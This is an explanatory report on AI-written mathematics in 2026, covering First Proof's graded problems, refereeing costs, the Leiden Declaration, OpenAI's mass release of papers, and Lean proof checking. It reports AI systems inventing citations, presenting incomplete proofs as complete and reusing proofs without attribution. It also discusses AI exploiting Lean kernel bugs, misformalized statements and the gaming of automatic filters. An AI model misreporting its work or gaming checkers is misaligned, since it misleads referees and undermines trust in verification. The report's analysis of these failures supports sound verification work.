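Like Tao, the referees complained about proofs that dwelt on routine steps and glossed over the hardest ones. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that would have settled the question immediately, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on lemmas that don't seem to appear in the works they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas.

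Guth could easily spot an invented theorem attributed to his own paper, but other errors were harder to find. In problem 5, ChatGPT used a published result as if it held everywhere, when it held only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions of total probability zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake.

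ProofCouncil described its answer to problem 4 as incomplete, and the UCLA harness did the same for problem 5. ChatGPT presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete proof, perhaps partly because it was prompted not to return until it had one.

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a long-standing conjecture about Möbius bands made of paper. He changed the setting so that a system could not apply his theorem directly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a solution unlike his own. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof. Two did not cite it, although they reused his labels for the parts of the figure. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected one of these two proofs immediately if a person had submitted it. So even when a problem's solution is not online, a very similar proof may be, and a pass meant that a proof was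 correct but not that it was original.

### Dollars and days

The four systems cost about $9,100 to run, an average of $234 per answer. ChatGPT's answers cost between $8 and $16 each, while ProofCouncil's failed attempt at problem 4 cost $951. Tao's figure of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem fits most of the harnesses' answers but is a little high for ChatGPT alone.

Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how many hours the referees worked, but the two-day meeting allows a rough estimate. Thirty people working two eight-hour days is 480 hours, or about 12 hours per answer and four to six hours per referee's report. This excludes the editors' time and the earlier refereeing of the human proofs.

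At $100 an hour, the referees' time would cost $48,000, about five times the computing cost. (First Proof actually gave them modest research funding.) A typical ChatGPT answer costs about $1,200 to check and $12 to compute, a ratio of 100 to 1. But checking ProofCouncil's failed attempt at problem 4 would have cost only slightly more than computing it, if the check took the average time. Harnesses narrow the gap partly because some of their computing cost goes to running other models that check the work first.

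Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). According to Moskowitz, some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that they took a mathematician hours to decipher. Wrong proofs could take even longer. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10.

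These figures support Tao's claim that checking has become the bottleneck, at least for someone using a single public model. AI proofs may still save time overall. The referees spent about 3.5 person-days for every passing answer, including the time they spent on failures, while the contributors to problem 5 had taken weeks. But the contributors to problem 7 found their counterexample after three or four hours of work, and checking one AI version of it may well have taken as long.

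The proportion of good results was similar when a colleague of the organiser Nikhil Srivastava used AI to generate questions rather than proofs. Over a few months it produced 100 questions, one of which was really good. First Proof doesn't test how well AI generates questions, and its organisers say they have no concrete proposal for doing so.

### Ten selected problems

Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, a system that solved six could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. ProofCouncil's six passes to ChatGPT's five are therefore only weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better, though it did at least as well on each problem that both answered.

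The problems are also not a random sample. Contributors proposed them, and the organisers tried them on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. None of those models solved any of the ten in the final set. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes the workshop where she and others prepared about 20 candidates. Her problem, which mixed probability with graph theory, went into a separate public set after OpenAI's rapid progress in combinatorics suggested that AI would soon solve it. This screening removed easy problems, so the scores probably understate how often AI can prove an ordinary lemma.

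Other features of the design made the test easier than real research. Every problem had a known solution of at most eight pages, while an open problem may have no short proof, or no proof at all. Contributors also had to state their problems precisely enough for a model to understand. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of published conjectures.

### The October batch

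First Proof ran a third batch in October, this time with problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's harness Siege and a new version of ProofCouncil. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers allowed negative scores to discourage the confident wrong answers that had taken up so much of the referees' time. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system should submit only when it is more than 50% confident.

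ProofCouncil solved nine problems, Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four, and Siege, which submitted only five answers, three. Humanize, built on an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), solved none and cost about $2,000. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

First Proof (2026) reports that Astra's ten answers cost $36 in October, compared with $117 for ChatGPT's in June, and that ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Thirty reviewers again met for two days, this time to grade at most 45 answers, which comes to at least 1.3 person-days per answer. The computing cost of an answer from OpenAI's model therefore fell by more than two-thirds, while expert time per answer fell by at most about an eighth. The comparison is coarse because the organisers scheduled two days both times, but the change is in the direction Tao's claim predicts.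 The better models also made fewer mistakes, which helped cut expert time per correct answer from about 3.5 person-days to 2.6.

Writing and citation improved less than correctness. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. The next batch is due in the first half of January 2027.

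Few other groups can assemble thirty specialists. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system that its developers tried on the October problems. They had a second language model compare the system's results with the published answers, and they caution that it did not review the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June referee reports to test AI checkers, comparing their verdicts with the referees' and blocking First Proof's website so that the checkers cannot look up the answers.

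## Referees and journals faced with AI-written mathematics

First Proof brought in thirty specialists for two days to grade about forty answers. Volunteers do similar work for mathematics journals all year, alongside their own research and teaching. Tao told Patel that scientists had built peer review to keep out amateur theories of little value, and that AI-generated submissions were now flooding the journals.

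### What a referee does

An editor decides whether a submitted paper is worth considering and, if so, asks one or more specialists to referee it. The referees judge whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new and important enough for the journal, and whether other mathematicians will be able to follow the text. They then recommend accepting the paper, asking for changes or rejecting it. A report usually takes months, mostly because the referee has to find the time, and a long or difficult paper can take more than a year.

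Most referees don't check every line. They concentrate on the places where arguments of that kind tend to break, and trust the author with the routine parts. This works because the author has normally checked the paper already. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, describes the long-standing norm that authors should understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If someone submits an AI proof they cannot follow, the referee may be the first person to check it.

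Journals generally don't pay referees, and Tao writes in his congress essay that referees work largely without credit and that people consider refereeing less prestigious than proving theorems. The system depends on people who submit papers also refereeing other people's. If each paper needs two reports, a mathematician who writes two papers a year should write four reports. Someone who uses AI to write 50 papers should write 100 reports, but might not be qualified to write any.

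### Are journals flooded?

Tao's claim in the essay is more cautious than the one he made to Patel. He predicts that AI proofs "will overwhelm" a system of volunteer referees unless mathematicians change their policies and culture. He also says that the literature was growing and refereeing was under strain before modern AI. He gives no count of submissions, so the essay cannot show how much AI has added to them.

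People who oversee mathematical publishing are alarmed. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), said that honest and competent use of AI as a research assistant seemed to be only a small part of what was going on, and that the much larger part was "a total mess where science itself is under attack". Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and could fill the literature with false results, which later papers would build on. Both remarks come from a press release calling for urgent action, which Silicon Reckoner (2026), a blog about mathematics and AI, reproduced in June. We should expect such a release to feature strong views. Agricola is well placed to know what editors are seeing, but her remark gives no figures for how many papers arrive or how many are wrong.

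Even accurate submission figures could mislead. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year, of which 60 are correct, and has room for 20. Then submissions double to 200, of which 90 are correct. The acceptance rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the share of correct papers falls from 60% to 45%, yet the journal has 50% more correct papers to choose from. An editor would see more submissions and more rejections, but couldn't tell from either how many papers were correct, because journals also reject correct papers that are not interesting enough.

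The other cases from 2026 are better evidence of a rising number of AI proofs than of falling quality. The backlog at the Erdős problems site kept growing, but Tao thought many of the waiting proofs were probably correct. First Proof's referees also found a larger share of answers correct in October than in June.

Better proofs don't necessarily make refereeing easier. An editor can often reject an amateur's theory of everything after a page or two, and Tao's wall is useful for this kind of rejection. But a 100-page proof that is probably right has to go to a specialist, who may need weeks to check it.

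### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had begun drafting rules before the largest wave of AI papers arrived. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months on a statement and published it on 2 June 2026 (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

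The declaration makes 23 recommendations: 11 for individual mathematicians, 8 for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and 4 for policymakers. The following bear most directly on refereeing.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Authors list the AI systems, proof assistants and other software they used, in a separate section of the paper |
| Reviewing | Authors give precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs |
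| Responsibility | The human authors alone answer for correctness and citations |
| Authorship | Credit goes to people and never to automated systems |
| Attribution | Authors search for the work an AI result drew on, and say so if they cannot identify it |
| Rigour | Organisations set standards for AI results, such as a human account of the main argument or outside review before submission |
| Publication | Results still appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books |

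Most of these would move work from the referee back to the author. A referee who knows that a language model wrote a proof can look first for invented citations and for theorems quoted in too strong a form, the errors that First Proof's referees kept finding. But disclosure depends on honesty, and if referees count any use of AI against a paper, authors will have a reason to hide it. Tao calls this the scenario to avoid "at all costs", and ends his own essay by saying that he used AI to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper.

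Alper and colleagues note that many journals and publishers already had guidelines on disclosure, but give no evidence of how well authors follow them. The closest thing to a test of any rule against careless submissions is First Proof's use of negative scores, under which Anthropic's Siege withheld half its answers. Such a rule should have that effect, but one system in one round isn't enough to show that the rule caused it.

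OpenAI objected to the rule on authorship when it published ten results in August. The company said it respected the declaration's signers but argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of real human intellectual work (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Its staff prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness but did not take credit for the arguments.

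OpenAI has a point, since a reader who sees only human names will assume that those people had the ideas. Journals could name the people who answer for a paper and separately state what produced the proof, which would also satisfy the disclosure rule. But people could still accept responsibility for an argument they don't understand, so Tao would also require authors to be able to give an expert talk on their result.

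A reader of Silicon Reckoner suggested that AI would create interesting work for mathematicians, since refuting plausible but flawed arguments is "the fun stuff". It may be fun when the argument fails in an instructive way. But one of First Proof's organisers called grading AI solutions painful and thankless, and a referee learns no mathematics from spending a day tracing a citation to a theorem that does not exist.

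The declaration's most obvious weakness is that it has no power over the companies. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and could only call for collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company said its mathematicians were surprised by the pace and were discussing how to tell everyone else (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

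OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine unpaid members include Tim Gowers and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), another member, traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to a protest statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

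The group asked mathematicians how a company should release so many results, and received more than 600 replies. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, OpenAI said it followed the group's advice to publish without waiting for people to check the proofs, or even to understand them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had welcomed the Leiden Declaration in June, supported this, saying it would waste resources for people to keep working on theorems already proved.

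This is a good argument for publishing quickly, but AGMAI had opened its recommendations by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, a practice it said it did not endorse. OpenAI took the group's advice on how to publish but did not stop the testing. Its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, calls it important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics.

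On 6 October OpenAI put 722 papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with its own procedures for revisions and citations. They covered 372 problems, some more than a century old, in fields from abstract algebra to quantum algorithms. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten.

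The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. The paper proves that none is above 7/8. By symmetry, none is below 1/8 either, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip where the zeros could lie. Earlier proofs had ruled out only thin regions along the edges of the strip, which narrow with distance from the real axis.

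It follows that Gauss's more accurate formula for the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly

x^(7/8)

For x = 10²⁴, this is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who proved the new result would receive "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)).

The proof is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem's formal statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. A specialist can therefore read nine lines to see exactly what the paper proves, and rely on the computer to check the steps. They also report that someone outside OpenAI repeated the computer check.

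Another of the papers was much harder to check. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The paper addresses the same question for fractions. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee would have to check all three. If each had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be only 86%.

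A failure of this kind had already happened. On 7 October OpenAI found a sign error in one paper and withdrew it along with two others. The error invalidated that paper's argument and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). By 10 October OpenAI had repaired fourteen more, bringing the total withdrawn or repaired to 2.4% of the 722 papers. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for mathematics at this level, but the figure is a minimum, because four days was too short for anyone to have read most of the papers.

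### Who could check them?

Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that 300 of the 719 remaining papers had a Lean proof of their main result. The often-repeated figure of 42% comes from this count, so it is a share of the papers and not of the 372 problems. The other 419 papers had no such proof. Applying the 42% to the problems would wrongly suggest a backlog of just over 200.

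At the pace of First Proof's October meeting, about 1.3 person-days per answer, those 419 papers would take experts 545 person-days, or more than two working years for one person. That estimate is too low, because the problems in First Proof had human proofs of at most 12 pages. The original 722 papers would have needed 1,444 full referee reports, at two per paper. If OpenAI had waited for journals, mathematicians would have spent years working on problems that the company already had solutions to.

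For the papers that did have Lean proofs, checking the steps needed no expertise. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of them and confirming that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". An outsider could therefore do one part of a referee's job for hundreds of research papers. The check did not show whether each formal statement matched the problem it was meant to solve, or whether the result was new or important.

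Specialists had to answer those questions, and sometimes they could do so quickly. Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a manifold, a curved space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which appeared two days after the release, he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. He had used the technique for years, so he could tell where the idea came from and what was surprising about its new use. An editor would want this kind of report, but each of the 372 problems would need a specialist with that kind of experience.

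Other mathematicians were angry, and some complained that OpenAI had published results they were working on themselves. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why the company needed to release hundreds of solutions at once. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought it regrettable that some people would probably abandon projects, but still considered the release a momentous event in the history of mathematics. AGMAI warned that research on closed models could create a two-tier system, with company laboratories ahead of everyone else. It left mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice.

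### AI systems as referees

If AI produces papers faster than people can referee them, journals could have AI referee them too. Tao supports a limited version of this. He suggests that journals could automatically flag papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent explanations, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. Experts would then spend less time on papers that would be rejected anyway.

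There is some evidence that AI can do more. In an essay that McBurnett quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology say that the leading models are "already highly effective" at finding errors and gaps in published mathematics. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026 and says that his views predate the work.)

McBurnett also describes how Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, posted a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. These errors did not settle the matter, since an author can often repair a false statement. The decisive flaw was that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove.

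McBurnett says no journal could match the speed and depth of this review, and he is probably right. But it took ninety people, who volunteered because the problem was the most famous in mathematics. A paper on an ordinary lemma would attract far fewer volunteers, and its editor would have to rely much more on the AI.

That would be risky, because authors can adapt to an automatic check. Suppose a filter passes 5% of wrong papers. Someone who submits one wrong paper has a 5% chance of getting through. But if they can have AI write 20 versions, and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

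1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the author can run the same filter before submitting, the journal will receive only the version that passes. In practice the mistakes would not be fully independent, so the true figure might be lower. But an AI system that learned from the rejections could do better than one that tried versions at random.

Tao makes the general form of this argument with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. He thinks generative AI is especially likely to exploit the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure, because it is built to produce output that looks satisfactory. A filter can also stop correct papers. If it passes 90% of them, it wrongly stops one in ten, so a journal should at least ask the author about the suspect step before rejecting a paper.

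Tao does not believe that journals can remove human referees. His other reason is that he regards refereeing as part of how other mathematicians come to accept a result and use it in their own work, so even an automatic filter that never made mistakes could not replace it.

Journals would then need more willing referees, or fewer papers to send them. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who supported the Leiden Declaration, avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can, and anyone who shares that preference is unlikely to referee it. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for refereeing and less for being first to solve a problem. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October similarly urged universities to change what they reward (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)). They suggested changes to reviewing and hiring that departments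 could make immediately, but acknowledged that many of the changes might temporarily add to the faculty's workload. They left publication as a possible subject for a later summit.

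## Proof assistants: how checking a proof became cheap

Referees need judgement to decide whether a result is important, but they can check a proof mechanically, one step at a time, and so can a computer. The strongest objection to what Tao said in March is that if AI writes its proofs in a language a computer can check, verification becomes easier along with generation and need not remain the bottleneck in mathematics.

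Computers had been checking proofs for decades, but somebody first had to rewrite each proof in a formal language, which took so long that few mathematicians bothered. In 2026 AI took over most of the rewriting.

### How Lean works

In many programming languages, every value has a type. For example, 5 is a whole number and "hello" is a piece of text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and each proof of the statement as a value, or term, of that type. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 has a term, while 2 + 2 = 5 has none. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that a term has the right type.

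Here is the earlier example, that two odd numbers add up to an even one, in Lean:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) :
    ∃ c, (2 * a + 1) + (2 * b + 1) = 2 * c :=
  ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that for any natural numbers a and b there is a number c whose double is the sum. The last line is the proof. It gives a + b + 1 as the value of c, then a proof that this value works. The word "omega" calls a tactic, which is a program that looks for proofs of a certain kind, in this case proofs of simple arithmetic.

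The tactic's output goes to the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel checks that a + b + 1 is a natural number and that the rest of the term proves (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). If the author had written a + b by mistake, the two sides would differ by 2 and the tactic would fail. Even if a bug made the tactic produce a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. Lean's reference manual explains that the kernel only checks proof terms, so bugs in tactics don't threaten the system. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

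Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of about 2.3 million lines of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written over nine years. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, an independent kernel, rechecks the whole library in 36.8 minutes, or roughly 1,000 lines a second, so checking the proofs takes far less time than writing them.

### Volunteers, then agents

Tao found out how much work formalization took when he learned Lean in October 2023. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes Tao's first attempt, a 10-page proof that he hoped to formalize in a week but that took nearly a month. The hard parts went smoothly, but he had to search Mathlib for a lemma to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

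His next project was much larger. That November he and three colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which says roughly that if adding pairs of numbers from a set gives unusually few different sums, the set must have a lot of structure. (The numbers from 1 to 10 are such a set, because 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 all give 7.) Four days after posting the paper, Tao asked for volunteers to formalize it. They divided the proof into lemmas of about five lines each, which volunteers signed up for in an online chat. Tao (2023) noted that contributors could prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument. AI did little more than help Tao complete lines of code.

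The volunteers formalized the 33-page paper in three weeks. Kevin Buzzard called this a spectacular data point in a post quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. But Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, pointed out that Tao got so much help because the project was famous. Mathlib also already contained most of the definitions the project needed.

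In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that a particular arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions, which fills about 25% of the space, is the densest possible. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, started to formalize the proof in March 2024 (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). Others joined them, and the team wrote a detailed plan and much of the code. In February 2026 the start-up Math, Inc. completed the formalization with its AI system, Gauss.

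EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* says that Gauss took five days to complete the eight-dimensional case and two weeks for the larger 24-dimensional one. It puts the 24-dimensional proof at over 200,000 lines, while Scientific American reports about 120,000. The larger figure may cover both proofs, since Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) puts the whole released version at about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000.

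The five days followed almost two years of work by people, so they are poor evidence of what the AI could do alone. The 24-dimensional case is better evidence because the company says it gave Gauss only the paper, although that proof builds on the eight-dimensional one.

### Class field theory and Fermat

In May 2026 Buzzard wanted to know whether anyone had formalized OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, reports that the company Logical Intelligence had formalized part of it within a week. The company's Lean code proved that the counterexample followed from a deep theorem of number theory, but did not prove that theorem.

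The missing part took more than 100 pages on paper. It relied on global class field theory, which describes an important family of ways to enlarge number systems such as the fractions. Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later he and his colleagues had nearly finished the easier, local half, but the global half had seemed out of reach. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization, which assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Alexeev steered the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, and confirmed that it proved some of the theorems he had been missing.

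Buzzard was also working on Fermat's Last Theorem, with a five-year grant of £1 million. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and about two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. People can find a subtle error in a very difficult proof, but finding this one took several experts months of work.

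Dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude formalized a simplified version of the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, gave them only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

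Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. The agents succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the platform kept a map of which theorems depended on which others, so many agents could work in parallel and reuse each other's results. It also stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof, which sped up checking.

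| Result | When | Time | Size | People | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | Late 2023 | 3 weeks | 33-page paper | Tao and volunteers | Completed some lines of code |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | 2024–26 | Nearly 2 years, then 5 days | Part of about 200,000 lines | A small team and volunteers | Finished the proof |
| Unit distance, with class field theory | June 2026 | 3 weeks | 1.2 million lines | One person steering | Wrote the code |
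| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million lines | One person giving occasional instructions | Wrote the code |

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost of the Fermat run at $300,000. The agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of words), and a comparable public model costs $50 per million tokens. The total comes to about $10 for each intermediate theorem. The estimate leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read, which would raise it, but the company pays less than the list price for its own computing.

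Most formalizations need far less background than Fermat's Last Theorem and can be much cheaper. Three Anthropic researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, using their personal subscriptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports formalizing seven research papers over six months on a $200-a-month subscription, or about $170 per paper. The price would be different if the work were billed by the token. Still, $170 is far less than the estimated $1,200 for having experts check one answer in First Proof's June round.

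Formalizing whole textbooks has also become feasible. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, turned 479 pages of analysis into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. In January, *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) suggested that AI might formalize most reasonably well-written mathematics textbooks and papers by the end of the year. That was too optimistic, since even in October most of OpenAI's papers came without a Lean proof of their main result.

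A small case from July shows how much checking time a formal proof can save. A colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that Sol had found to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines written by Anthropic's Fable. He needed less than five minutes to see that the result was stated correctly, using only concepts from Mathlib, and that Lean accepted the proof.

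### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard spent part of those five minutes checking that the formal statement matched what people meant, which Lean could not do for him. Lean's kernel checks only that a proof matches the formal statement. A formal statement that differs from the intended meaning is called a misformalization.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that however large a number n you choose, there is a prime p above it such that p + 2 is also prime. In Lean this becomes:

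```lean
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

Suppose an AI system leaves out the condition p > n and then proves the result:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

Lean accepts this because 3 and 5 are both prime. The proof is valid, but despite the theorem's impressive name, it shows only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

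A careful reader would notice this omission, but the error may also lie in a definition. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The equation (n − 5) + 5 = n is true for integers, but for natural numbers in Lean it fails at n = 3, where the left side is 5. A system could therefore "disprove" a true conjecture by exploiting a convention that the person who stated it forgot.

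*Beyond the Library* points out that no mechanical test can confirm that a formal statement matches its original. Some AI tools score the match, but *From Solvers to Research* notes that the score may reduce reviewing work without establishing that the two statements mean the same thing.

Sometimes a proof fails to answer the question even though the statement is exactly as intended. Lean's *Comparator*, the documentation for a checking tool, gives the example of a challenge that asks a system to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to its answer. The system can instead fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

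### Axioms and kernel bugs

A formal proof can also assume too much. Lean lets authors add axioms, and if one leads to a contradiction, any statement can be proved from it. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this to make Lean display its usual blue ticks next to a proof of the theorem only a few lines long.

The security company had found two parts of Lean that gave different results for the same string operation. If someone asked for one character from an extremely distant position in a string, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled program returned the whole string. To speed up proofs, Lean has a feature that runs the compiled program and accepts its result without checking it. The company combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction.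 The kernel was not at fault. Lean records the unchecked result as an extra axiom, so anyone who had listed the proof's axioms would have seen it.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, and people found two in July 2026. In its release notes, Lean (2026) credits the first to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The second became known after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

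de Moura, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes that the kernel skipped a check on certain unusual definitions, so it could accept an invalid term as a proof of anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

Nanoda, an independent kernel that mathematicians use as a second opinion, had also wrongly accepted this proof. A week-old version of nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. The nanoda bug was already public and had a fix. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report.

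A second kernel protects less against an AI system than against an honest mistake. If each kernel had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a given faulty proof, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million. But a system that searches for weaknesses can build one proof that exploits a bug in each kernel. Training that rewards an AI system whenever Lean accepts its output also rewards it for finding such a proof. Tao had the same worry about weather simulations. The known bugs are rare, though, and the developers fixed each of them quickly, so they justify stricter checks but not distrust of formal proofs in general.

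### Stricter checks and Palomar

Lean's manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, meaning they might exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It recommends a series of increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | Finds gaps in the proof itself | Gaps in earlier results, extra axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals those gaps and axioms | Code that bypasses the kernel |
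| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Corrupted files, deliberate tampering |
| Comparator with a second kernel | Isolates the proof and compares its statement with a trusted copy | A wrong trusted statement, bugs in every kernel used |

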